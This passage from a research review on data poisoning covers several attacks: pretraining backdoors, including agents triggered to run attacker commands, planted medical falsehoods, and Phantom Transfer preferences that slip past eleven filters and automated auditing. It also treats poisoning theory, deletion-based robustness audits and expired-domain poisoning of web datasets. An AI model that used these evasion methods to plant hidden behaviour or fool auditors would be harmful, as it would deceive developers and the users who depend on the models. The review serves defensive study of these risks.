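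The failure of the last attack contradicts earlier work in which safety training did not remove backdoors. In that work, however, researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues also suggest their models may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer. They trained each model on only about 5% of the data in the full run they were imitating.

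Zhang and colleagues also lowered the amount of poison in the gibberish attack in tenfold steps. The attack still clearly persisted at 0.001% of the data, or 1 million tokens, but they do not claim a clear effect at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. This agrees reasonably well with the results of Souly and colleagues, who found a threshold between 100 documents (168,000 tokens) and 250 documents (420,000 tokens).

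In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues extended the test to a more complex behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared. Poison again made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. Post-training, which ended with reinforcement learning on computer tasks, used only clean data.

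With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for 1.7 billion and 93% for 4 billion. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. Allowing 32 attempts raises these rates. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 93% would correspond to about 8% per attempt. However, an attacker may need only one success, and a deployed agent gets many chances to fail.

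The backdoor had little visible effect before post-training, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive instructions. It appeared after fine-tuning, and the later stages barely changed it. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could miss it. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

Hu and colleagues compared two styles of poison and found that ordinary prose describing the behaviour as a fact generally worked better than sample conversations demonstrating it. This prose has no fixed format that a filter could search for, so the more effective poison is probably also harder to detect.

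Attacks on the 4-billion-parameter model still sometimes succeeded when poison made up 0.0005% of the data, or 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' study. But the 93% result used 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many. This fits Souly and colleagues' caution that more complex behaviours may require more poison. Rando and Carlini took part in all three pretraining studies, so none is a fully independent replication of the others.

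### False medical claims in the training text

False information in training data can harm anyone who asks the model about that topic, even without a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in a *Nature Medicine* study by inserting false medical information into the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, and training models on the result. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from the US health research agency AHRQ, summarises the study.

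According to NYU Langone, where the team works, corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medically harmful output. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the attack at that level replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens, using about 2,000 articles, and that harmful content rose by 4.8%. This increase is modest and applies to the subjects the attacker chose, so it is not comparable with the amplification figures for spam filters.

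The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the common open benchmarks for medical language models, which presumably contain few questions that depend on the false claims. Filters based on perplexity or toxicity would also have little to detect, since a false article can be fluent and inoffensive.

The team instead checked the model's answers against a *knowledge graph*, a database of established relations between medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. A defender would also need to know how often the check flags correct answers, because false alarms could make it impractical.

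### How poison affects general quality

Backdoors and false beliefs leave most output unchanged. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measure the loss of quality on ordinary text instead. For each model they trained a clean twin with the same design, amount of training and learning schedule, and computed

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1,

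with both perplexities measured on clean text. A Δ of 0.02 means that poison made perplexity 2% worse. The models had 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison was either gibberish or a switch into French, at larger shares than in the backdoor studies.

Halder and colleagues found that Δ is roughly Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of tokens, C is a constant and a is not a whole number. Both C and a changed during training and varied between models. At the end of the planned training, both were higher for larger models. However, the largest model's listed training budget of 39.9 billion tokens is about twice what their formula gives for its size, so longer training may explain part of that difference.

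### Why a smooth learner gives ε²

A non-integer exponent is surprising because a simple argument predicts a = 2. Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data minimises

L(θ) = (1 − ε) L_clean(θ) + ε L_poison(θ).

Suppose that there is only one weight θ, and that θ₀ is the best value for clean data. The slope of L_clean at θ₀ is zero, because θ₀ is the bottom of the curve. Poison adds a slope of about εg, where g is the slope of L_poison at that point. The weight therefore moves until the curvature H of the clean loss produces an equal slope in the other direction:

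θ − θ₀ ≈ −εg/H.

So the weight moves in proportion to ε. Near the bottom of a smooth curve, the loss rises with the square of the distance, which gives

increase in clean loss ≈ ½H(θ − θ₀)² ≈ ε²g²/(2H).

For example, let the clean loss be ½θ² and the poison loss ½(θ − 3)². With 1% poison, training settles at θ = 0.03 and the clean loss rises by 0.00045. With 2% poison, it settles at 0.06 and the clean loss rises by 0.0018, four times as much. Halder and colleagues prove the same result for any number of weights, provided that the losses equal their power series and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum.

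Under this law, small amounts of random poison are almost harmless on average, and cutting the poison tenfold cuts the harm a hundredfold. The law does not apply to the spam classifier attacked by Koh and colleagues. The hinge loss has a kink, and the weights that minimise it do not minimise test error, so even a small shift in the weights can raise the error in proportion to the size of the shift.

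The quadratic law also helps explain how a backdoor can coexist with good test scores. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) exactly solves a small model, a single artificial neuron trained on Gaussian data. Clean accuracy changes only by order ε², while the backdoor's success depends on both ε and the strength of the trigger. An attacker with 100 times less poison needs a trigger 10 times stronger against a linear classifier, but only about 3 times stronger against a neuron that learns its own features.

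Seddik and Seddik call this consistent with the findings of Souly and colleagues, but it explains only part of them. In Seddik and Seddik's model, a smaller share of poison still requires a stronger trigger, whereas Souly and colleagues diluted the poison more than 20-fold without changing the trigger.

### How heavy tails change the exponent

If the exponent is not 2, one of the smooth argument's assumptions fails. Halder and colleagues propose a mechanism that combines *heavy-tailed* data, in which rare extreme values carry much of the information, with a learner that truncates extreme values at a limit τ that depends on the amount of poison.

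Suppose a quantity U exceeds t with probability t^(−q), so that a smaller q means a heavier tail. Truncating U at τ lowers its average by about τ^(−(q−1)), because the learner loses the genuine extremes. If a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, poisoned points at the limit can shift the average by about ετ. A higher limit preserves more clean information but gives each poisoned point more influence. The best limit makes the two errors about equal.

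With q = 2 and 1% poison, the best limit is τ = 10. Truncation contributes an error of 1/10 = 0.1 and poison adds 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, for a total of 0.2 if the two errors are in the same direction. With 4% poison, the best limit falls to 5 and the total error rises to 0.4. The loss is the square of the error, so it rises from 0.04 to 0.16. Four times the poison therefore does four times the harm, while under the smooth argument it would do sixteen times the harm.

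In general, the average moves on the order of ε^(1−1/q), the same form as the rate for data with bounded k-th moments in the section on displacement. The loss scales as the square of this, ε^(2−2/q). If the limit stayed fixed as ε changed, the poison's effect would again vary smoothly with ε, without the fractional exponent.

### Why the order of limits matters

The exponent also depends on P/D, the ratio of parameters to training examples. Halder and colleagues show this in a model where each example gives information about only one parameter.

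Suppose first, as in the case worked out above, that there is enough data for every parameter to receive many clean and many poisoned examples. The poison then shifts each parameter slightly, by about ετ, and the average squared error is (ετ)².

Suppose that P/D stays fixed while ε shrinks towards zero. Each parameter has only a few examples, and most have no poisoned ones. A fraction of parameters proportional to ε have a poisoned example and too little clean data to outweigh it, so they move by about τ. The average squared error is then of order ετ², which is much larger than if the same total movement were spread evenly across all parameters. If every parameter moves by 0.01, the average squared error is 0.0001, but if 1% of them move by 1 and the rest do not move, it is 0.01.

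The loss from truncation in this case is about τ^(−q), and balancing it against ετ² gives an exponent of q/(q + 2). The table shows how much the harm grows when the amount of poison doubles.

| Clean data | Plentiful data for each parameter | Few examples for each parameter |
|---|---|---|
| q = 2 | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| q = 3 | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |
| q = 4 | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |

When harm grows more slowly with the amount of poison, it also shrinks more slowly as a defender removes poison. With q = 2, cutting the poison by a factor of 100 cuts the harm by a factor of 100 if data are plentiful, but only by a factor of 10 if data are scarce. The limits of plentiful data and vanishing poison do not commute.

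### What is proved and what is a hypothesis

Halder and colleagues prove the quadratic law, the truncation law and both exponents for a model with one parameter per example, but not for language models. Their simulations match the predicted exponents.

They argue that limited training time acts as the truncation for language models. The model quickly learns the directions in which the loss curves steeply and learns flat directions later, so stopping at time T leaves the flattest ones unlearned. If the curvature spectrum has enough nearly flat directions, this cutoff resembles the truncation of heavy-tailed data. They found signs of such a spectrum in a 168-million-parameter model trained on 3 billion tokens, although they mark part of the measurement as numerically unreliable.

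Halder and colleagues also have to assume that training stopped near a particular time, which gets later as ε shrinks. This is the weakest step in their argument, because their experiments compare different amounts of poison at the same training time. At any fixed time, their approximate formula is the sum of a term in ε and a term in ε². Over a limited range of ε, this sum can look like a fractional power. Its slope on a logarithmic plot is exactly 1.5 where the two terms are equal, even without a heavy tail. Halder and colleagues argue that a linear term alone cannot account for their larger models, but training models at much smaller values of ε would be a clearer test.

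The fitted law probably won't hold for arbitrarily small ε, because the scarce-data exponent may take over once ε falls below the effective ratio of parameters to data. The law therefore gives no reliable estimate of the general damage from 250 corrupted documents among 260 billion tokens.

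## Experiments on fine-tuning data that passes text filters

Fine-tuning data sets are small enough for a developer to screen every example with another language model before training. This screening can catch an odd trigger phrase or a harmful instruction. Researchers have built poisoned examples whose text contains nothing odd or harmful, and measured how many pass the filter and how they affect the trained model.

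### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through text unrelated to that preference, an effect they named *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a *teacher* model a standing instruction to love cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They delete every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a *student* model on the rest, without the cat instruction. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

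A filter that searches these sequences for cats finds nothing, because the signal lies in which digits the teacher chose. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the signal to the positions where teacher and student would have predicted different digits. Leaving those positions out of training removed the effect.

However, subliminal learning seems to work mostly when teacher and student share a starting point. *Phantom Transfer* notes that it almost vanished when GPT-4o taught a Qwen model. It also depends on the training method. *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to them. The correction's *rank* limits how many independent directions it can use. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, but neither transferred when they retrained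 all the weights.

For the effect to appear, the student usually also needs the same standing instruction in testing as in training. In one case, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under its default instruction, but in only 13% with no instruction. Before training, the rate was 9%.

### From numbers to ordinary text

*Phantom Transfer* tried to turn this effect into a practical attack that uses ordinary text and works on student models unrelated to the teacher. A teacher model was instructed to love one of four targets (Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom) and to answer the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a public fine-tuning set, as briefly as possible. The researchers then deleted answers that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target. Another language model, which had been told about the attack, rated each remaining answer three times,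 and the researchers removed any answer that received a rating above zero.

The remaining data looked like it was for teaching a model to be brief. For example, when asked what an API is, the teacher instructed to love the UK answered "A software intermediary." The researchers also made a clean control set with the same teacher and the same request for brevity, but no instruction to love anything.

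They fine-tuned four students and asked each one 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country". The table shows how often the students named the target when the teacher was Gemma-3.

| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| Reagan | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Stalin | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |

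Students in the table named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with at most 2% for students trained on control data. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the average was 37%. The researchers give 51% as the average over both teachers, but their tables imply 44%. GPT-4.1's average was lower partly because its pro-Stalin data had almost no effect on any student, and the researchers suspect that it declined to play the part. Its data for the other three targets worked much better on GPT-4.1 itself (90% to 96%) than on the other students (10% to 68%). The data may therefore still work better when the teacher and student start from the same model, although Gemma-3's data show no such advantage.

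Transfer to three more students, each trained on 20,000 examples, ranged from 6% to 96%:

| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

An attacker would have had trouble predicting these rates, since the same preference transferred almost completely to Qwen3 and almost not at all to Gemma-4. Results for 30 public figures were just as uneven. On the largest student in that test, mentions rose by at least 10 percentage points for 11 figures, including Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela, and did not rise for 7, including George Orwell and Pablo Picasso.

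The attack's success on Llama-3.1 suggests a different mechanism from the one behind the number sequences, because Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in that model. One proposed explanation is that all these models learn similar associations between styles of wording and the targets during pretraining, but nobody has identified the wording responsible. The main open-weight students in *Phantom Transfer* were trained with LoRA at rank 8, so it is unclear whether the attack works with full fine-tuning.

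Naming a favourite country is a mild harm, but the poison also seems to have reduced general ability. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on Gemma-3's control data, but between 23% and 36% after training on the poisoned versions. GPT-4.1 fell from 70% to between 50% and 64%. The cause is unclear. A developer with the control model would notice such a drop, but a real victim would not have that model.

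### Eleven defences

The researchers tried eleven defences on the data, including a baseline that deleted 10% of the examples at random. They tested the baseline and five of the other defences on all four students, with Gemma-3 as the teacher. An "informed" defence used knowledge of the target and how the attack worked, or compared the data with the clean control set.

| Defence | Method | Target named after training |
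|---|---|---|
| None | | 51% |
| Random deletion | deletes 10% of examples | 56% |
| Word frequency | deletes examples with words that are unusually common in the data | 52% |
| Word frequency, informed | the same, compared with the clean control set | 53% |
| Language-model judge | looks for suspicious themes and deletes matching examples | 53% |
| Judge, informed | deletes anything that might favour the target | 48% |
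| Paraphrase | has another model rewrite every answer | 36% |

These filters work on cruder poison. The basic versions caught every example with an inserted trigger word, and the informed ones caught every example in a set designed to give a model a Hitler persona. On the new poison, no filter deleted more than 5.8% of the answers. The basic versions deleted 3.6% and 7.8% of clean answers, so this is no better than their false-alarm rate. The filters rely on a poisoned example containing some visible sign of its purpose, which the new examples lacked.

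Paraphrasing helped most but did not remove the preference, so the signal must lie partly in the content of the answers and not only in their exact wording.

Four more defences looked for outliers among *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a general-purpose sentence model computes from each prompt and answer. Activation clustering looks for separate groups, while spectral signatures and a refinement called SPECTRE look for directions with unusual variance. An isolation forest finds points that a few random cuts separate from the rest. The researchers tested these defences on GPT-4.1 Mini, which named the target 63% of the time without a filter. Across the four filters, the average ranged from 50% to 63%.

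This is weak evidence against geometric detectors in general, because every example in the data was poisoned, and an outlier detector needs a clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The spectral method also lacked an advantage it had on images, where it used a model that had trained on the poison and amplified it. A general sentence model has not trained on the poison, so there is no reason to expect it to amplify the poison.

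The eleventh defence was a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison. It sorted answers into five classes, one clean and one for each of the four targets, and the researchers kept only the answers it labelled clean. Its accuracy was about 30% according to the paper's main text and 40% according to an appendix, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering reduced the rate to 0% for Stalin, whose data the classifier recognised best, but the rate remained between 34% and 56% for the other three targets.

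A classifier can do so badly because each short answer contains little evidence. Suppose a certain word appears in 10% of clean answers and 12% of poisoned ones. One answer with that word is almost no evidence of poisoning, but in 10,000 poisoned answers the word appears about 1,200 times instead of 1,000, an excess of almost seven standard deviations. Comparing whole data sets could therefore expose poison that no example-by-example filter can remove. If only 2% of the 10,000 answers were poisoned, however, the expected count would be 1,004, an excess too small to distinguish from chance variation of about 30 either way.

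Surviving eleven defences is also far weaker than a proof of undetectability. A twelfth might work.

### Auditing the trained model

A developer can also look for the harm after training. The researchers used Petri, an automated auditing tool, to have a language model question each student model and rate how much its behaviour needed attention. Under the default settings, students with a planted preference for Reagan scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10, and a clean model scored 6.4.

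Asking the students about their loyalties and favourite things worked better. A judging model concluded that something was wrong in every such test of the pro-Reagan students, but also in 30% of tests of the clean model. It seldom identified the problem, mentioning Reagan in its explanations in 40% of tests of GPT-4.1, 30% of tests of Gemma-3, and none of the tests of the other two.

The researchers then built a backdoor version, which made students favour Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The backdoor still worked after filtering by the informed judge and after paraphrasing. When the students were questioned directly, the judge now found something wrong in 0% to 80% of tests, depending on the student, and never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. General questions reveal a preference that appears across prompts, but an auditor who does not know the trigger has little reason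 to mention Reagan when asking about religion.

### How much poison the attack needs

The main caveat is that the training sets contained no clean examples unless the researchers stated otherwise. The results therefore apply to a developer who takes an entire data set from an untrusted model, which does happen, rather than one who misses a few bad examples among many good ones.

One experiment did mix in clean answers, with Catholicism as the target and Gemma-3 as the student. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as a set of 4,000 and 6,000. Success depended on the poisoned share rather than the count. Both sets were 40% poisoned, which is a poison fraction (poisoned examples divided by clean ones) of 67%, over 20 times the 3% used against the spam classifiers. The backdoor version used equal amounts of poisoned and clean data. *Phantom Transfer* therefore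 does not show that a small undetected fraction is enough to plant a preference.

The effect also depended on how open-ended the prompts were. With 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time with 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended prompts. More open-ended prompts presumably leave more room for the teacher's preference to affect its answers.

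How suspicious a training example looks can be a poor guide to how much harm it does. The researchers also made poisoned data by adjusting a teacher model's internal activations instead of instructing it. Many of the resulting answers openly praised the target, and nobody filtered them, yet they mostly affected the students less than the filtered answers did.

### Topic-based poison at 2% of the data

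Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested filters on data with a more realistic share of poisoned examples. In their scenario, a developer fine-tunes a model on conversations that users contribute, and one contributor wants the finished model to reveal other users' questions. In each poisoned example, a user asks for a question on some topic and receives an ordinary question on that topic. They added 100 of these to 5,040 clean examples, a poison fraction of 2%.

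On a set of mathematics problems, the attacker recovered 8.4% of the other users' questions almost word for word from Qwen2.5-14B, up from 2.4% without poison. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose only from 2.3% to 2.8%. In most cases, the models' performance on their intended task changed little, so measuring excess error would again miss most of the harm.

Furukawa and Oprea then ran three text anomaly detectors on the mathematics data. CVDD learns a few vectors that describe normal text, DATE learns to solve artificial language tasks on the data, and SIK converts embeddings so that isolated texts are easier to find. Each detector flagged the 2% of texts it rated most anomalous. A language-model judge also rated the quality and safety of each example.

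They scored the filters with *F1*, which combines two rates. Precision P is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall R is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is 1 for a perfect filter and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall does, so a filter cannot score well by flagging everything or by flagging a single obvious case. CVDD did best when it read only the answers, with an F1 of 0.378, compared with about 0.02 for random flagging. It flagged 103 answers, of which 38 were poisoned (precision 0.369), and missed 60 of the 98 distinct poisoned answers (recall 0.388). Five of the ten combinations of filter and text found no poison, and the judge did no better than chance.

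A different filter might have done better. The poisoned requests covered only five topics in one fixed wording, with 20 examples per topic. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, so a detector that scored only the requests probably saw about five poisoned texts. Counting repeated requests might have exposed all 100 examples. The detectors flag unusual texts rather than repeated ones, much as the neighbour filter misses a tight cluster. A cut of 5% instead of 2% would also have removed at least as much poison, but more clean data with it.

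They did not retrain the models on the filtered data, but they also ran the attack with only 50 poisoned examples. With 50, the recovery rate for Qwen2.5-14B was 8.8%, about the same as with 100. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6%, compared with 6.5% with 100 and 1.8% with none. CVDD would have left about 60 poisoned examples, so much of the harm would probably have remained.

### Count or share

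Whether a small undetected remainder matters in a large data set depends on what makes poison effective. If it is the count, adding clean data offers no protection. If it is the share, clean data dilutes the harm. The experiments disagree:

| Study | Planted behaviour | What success depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | gibberish, German or compliance after a trigger | mainly count |
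| *SilentCall* | a backdoor | mainly count |
| Furukawa and Oprea | a training question in reply to a request for one | count |
| *Homeopathic Learning* | German for one particular user | neither alone |
| *Phantom Transfer* | a general preference | share |

Furukawa and Oprea kept 100 poisoned examples and increased the training set from 2,500 examples to 10,000. The recovery rate rose from 6.8% to 7.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and, on a different data set, from 6.0% to 6.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Since the rate is a share of the training questions, the same 100 examples exposed about four times as many questions in the larger set.

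One possible explanation for most of these results is that clean data counteract a general tendency but not a triggered behaviour. Suppose a single number in the model sets how strongly it favours the UK. Each poisoned answer pulls this number towards 1, and each clean answer pulls it equally hard towards 0. The number settles at the share of answers that are poisoned, which is 0.4 for both 2,000 in 5,000 and 4,000 in 10,000. Suppose a second number controls the response to a phrase that occurs only in poisoned examples. Clean examples don't pull that number back, so enough poisoned examples will bring it close to 1 however much clean data there is, much like the spam filter's weight for a word that never occurs in clean mail.

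The attack on user questions fits this reading even though it has no secret trigger, because people who submit mathematics problems rarely ask the model to invent a problem. The law for perplexity on ordinary text, in which the harm grows with the share of poisoned data, also fits.

This is an interpretation, and some evidence counts against it. Clean data slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia, although the data presumably contained no trigger, and too much clean data also weakened the behaviour in *Homeopathic Learning*. The strength of each example could also explain the difference. A reply in German shows the behaviour directly, while a brief answer from a pro-UK teacher model shows only a faint sign of its preference, so a student model may need such answers in a large part of its data.

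An experiment could separate the two explanations by planting two behaviours, replies in German and a faint preference, each with and without a trigger. The researchers would fix the number of poisoned examples, add increasing amounts of clean data, and keep the number of poisoned examples per update comparable. If opposing data matter, both behaviours should hold steady with a trigger and weaken without one as clean data grow. If the strength of each example matters instead, the German replies should hold steady and the preference should weaken, with or without a trigger.

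A further test would add clean examples that contain the trigger but have normal answers. If the first explanation is right, the triggered behaviours should then start to depend on the share. The test would need little compute, since each fine-tuning run on an open model in *Phantom Transfer* took about an hour on one graphics processor.

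## Evidence from real data sets and deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew which points were corrupted because they had planted them. Data collected in ordinary use have no labels marking corrupted points, but researchers can still measure how much a result depends on a few points and how easily an outsider could have supplied some of them.

### Dropping the most influential points

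A *sensitivity audit* measures how much a result would change if a few of the existing data points were missing. It assumes no attacker and does not check whether any point is false. Trying every possible deletion would take too long. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, calculate that testing every way to drop 16 of 16,500 households would take over 10⁴⁶ years at one second per test.

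Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, replaced this search with a sum. They give every data point a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the result changes as the weight of point n changes. This rate is the point's *influence score*, ψₙ. Dropping a set S of points then gives

change in the result ≈ −(sum of ψₙ over the points in S).

The auditor drops the k points with the highest scores to lower the result as much as k deletions can. Refitting once without those points shows whether the prediction was right.

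For a line y = βx fitted by least squares, the score is

ψₙ = xₙrₙ / Σx²,

where rₙ is the residual, the amount by which the point lies above the line, and Σx² runs over all the data. Suppose there are 1,000 points, Σx² is 1,000 and the fitted slope is 0.05. Nine of the points have x = 2 and a residual of 3, so each has a score of 6/1,000 = 0.006. Their sum is 0.054, and the predicted slope without them is −0.004. The exact slope is −0.006, so deleting 0.9% of the data does reverse the sign.

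Broderick and colleagues applied the method to published economic studies, including a trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households) with about 16,500 households in Mexico. In that trial, access to loans lowered business profit by an estimated $4.55 per fortnight, with a standard error of $5.88. They predicted from the influence scores that dropping one particular household would raise the estimate by $4.95, and refitting without that household gave the expected gain of $0.40. Dropping 15 households gave a statistically significant estimated gain of $7.03.

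The original estimate was already indistinguishable from zero, which makes the first reversal less striking. But removing that same household also cut the estimate's variance by about 70%, lowering the standard error to $3.19.

More precise results can also be fragile. A study of Oregon's lottery for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, found improvements in seven measures of health, most with p values well below 0.01. Broderick and colleagues could reverse the sign of most of these effects by dropping about 0.5% of the roughly 22,000 respondents. For one measure, dropping 10 people made the effect statistically insignificant.

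A larger sample does not fix this. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but the effect of deleting a fixed share of the data does not. If the influence scores follow a bell curve, deleting the most influential 1% moves the estimate by about 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 points and by 27 with a million. The theorems on resilience give bounds on this deletion effect, which is measured here in one direction on real data.

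Deleting outliers beforehand may not help. Researchers studying cash transfers in Mexican villages had removed households with very high consumption from their data. Broderick and colleagues found that the result for better-off households, the group affected by this trimming, was still much more sensitive to dropping a small share of the data than the result for poor households.

Rankings of AI systems can be even more sensitive to a few data points. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, changed the top-ranked model by dropping 0.003% of the preferences. They found MT-bench rankings notably more robust and attribute this to its expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts.

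### Where the approximation fails

A point can pull the fitted line so close to itself that its residual looks harmless. Suppose four points lie at (1, −1) and a fifth at (4, 6). The fitted line through the origin has a slope of 1. The fifth point has a residual of 2 and a score of 4 × 2/20 = 0.4, so the approximation predicts that removing it would lower the slope to 0.6. Removing it actually lowers the slope to −1.

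Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, use an exact formula that differs only in the denominator:

fall in the slope = (sum of xₙrₙ over the dropped points) / (sum of x² over the points that remain).

Here that is 8/4 = 2, which changes the slope from 1 to −1. The two formulas nearly agree when the deleted points contribute little to Σx², as in the example with 1,000 points.

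Another approach, greedy search, drops the most influential point, refits and repeats. Huang and colleagues found that methods that add up separate scores could miss real fragility even with a single explanatory variable, for example when a small clump of points lay far from the rest. Greedy search was the only method that passed all their tests. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) also proves that greedy search finds the best pair to delete in some cases where the effects of two influential points partly cancel.

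Greedy search removes points one at a time and cannot put one back, so it can miss the best set of three, which may exclude the most influential single point. Konrad and Kuschnig found this failure in data from a microcredit trial in Mongolia, where an early choice led the search away from the best sets and the gap between its sets and the best ones kept growing.

Their own algorithm starts with a guess η at the largest possible change. It scores each point by xr + ηx², then calculates the exact change from deleting the k points with the highest scores. That change becomes the next η, and the process repeats until the selected set stays the same. They prove that the final set is optimal. The algorithm typically needed three rounds and took less than 0.2 seconds on a million points.

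Konrad and Kuschnig report that deleting one observation flips the sign of the estimated effect in two of seven microcredit trials, and that deleting 15 is enough to flip it in each of the seven. Their guarantee covers a single coefficient, with the adjustment for other variables held fixed rather than repeated after each deletion.

### Proving that a result is robust

An audit can miss a small set of decisive points even when one exists. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) found that ruling out such sets remained a serious computational problem in regressions with three or more dimensions. In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) then computed guarantees for regressions with hundreds of dimensions. The table shows five of the 14 regressions they audited. The third column gives the fewest deletions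 found to reverse the sign, and the last gives a number of deletions below which no set can reverse it.

| Regression | Data points | Deletions known to suffice | Deletions certainly needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers, better-off households, first period | 4,543 | 5 (0.1%) | 5 (0.1%) |
| Cash transfers, poor households, third period | 10,368 | 555 (5.4%) | 178 (1.7%) |
| Economic growth reported by dictatorships and democracies | 3,895 | 110 (2.8%) | 29 (0.7%) |
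| Oregon, days without health problems that limit activity | 21,881 | 72 (0.3%) | 21 (0.1%) |
| Oregon, self-reported good health | 23,361 | 257 (1.1%) | 77 (0.3%) |

In the first row, the minimum number of deletions needed is exactly five. In the other rows, it lies between the values in the last two columns.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also constructed two almost identical data sets to show why approximations can mislead. In both, a yes-or-no variable equals 1 for only about 1% of the points. The regression estimate from one data set keeps its sign after any 158 deletions, but a small change to that variable in the other lets very few deletions flip the sign. Neither the influence sum nor greedy search detected the difference. Categories with few members are common in real data, and deleting most of a category can leave the regression with almost no data for estimating that category's effect.

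### Why dropping differs from adding

A deletion audit can put an upper bound on the harm that corrupted points have already done. If someone added at most k false points to a data set, deleting those points would recover the clean result, so the harm cannot exceed the largest change from deleting k points or fewer. In the study of economic growth, for example, 28 invented rows could not have changed the sign of the result, wherever they lay and even if a filter missed them.

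This argument does not cover an adversary who replaced genuine points, because deleting the replacements does not restore the originals. It is also no reason to think that an influential point is false, and nobody has suggested, for example, that the decisive household in Mexico was invented.

The audit also does not limit what an attacker could add next. In the example with 1,000 points, reversing the slope took nine deletions, but adding a single point at x = 10 and y = −10 would change it from 0.05 to −0.045. If a filter rejected any point with x beyond 2 or y beyond 3.1 in either direction, the attacker would need to add nine points. Without such a limit, a data set can pass a deletion audit and still be vulnerable to one new point. The certificates computed for sphere and slab filters address the problem of added points.

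### Ordinary label errors

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports an average label error rate of at least 3.3% across the test sets of ten widely used benchmarks. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and people then reviewed them. The figure does not cover training labels.

Wrong test labels distort the measured harm without changing the model. If 3.3% of the labels in a two-class test set were wrong at random, a perfect classifier would appear to have 3.3% error. The measured difference between any two classifiers would also shrink by 6.6%, so 21 percentage points of excess error would look like 19.6. The classifiers' ranking would not change, which is consistent with the study's finding that correcting the labels did not affect how the models ranked. Errors concentrated on difficult examples could have a larger effect.

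An error rate of 3.3% is close to the share of training data poisoned in the attacks on the spam classifiers, but ordinary errors are rarely coordinated and usually do less harm. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which modern neural networks tolerated large amounts of random label noise.

### Who could have altered web-scale data

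Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get poisoned examples into a large training set. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy or copyright prevent the maintainers from distributing the images, so each user has to download them. Some of the domain names have expired by then, and anyone who buys one can change the images that later users download from it.

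The researchers checked ten such collections in 2022 and later added three newer ones. The table lists some of them, and its last column shows whether the maintainers published cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal any change to an image) after the researchers warned them.

| Collection | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 | Hashes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | yes |
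| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | no |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | yes |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | yes |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | yes |

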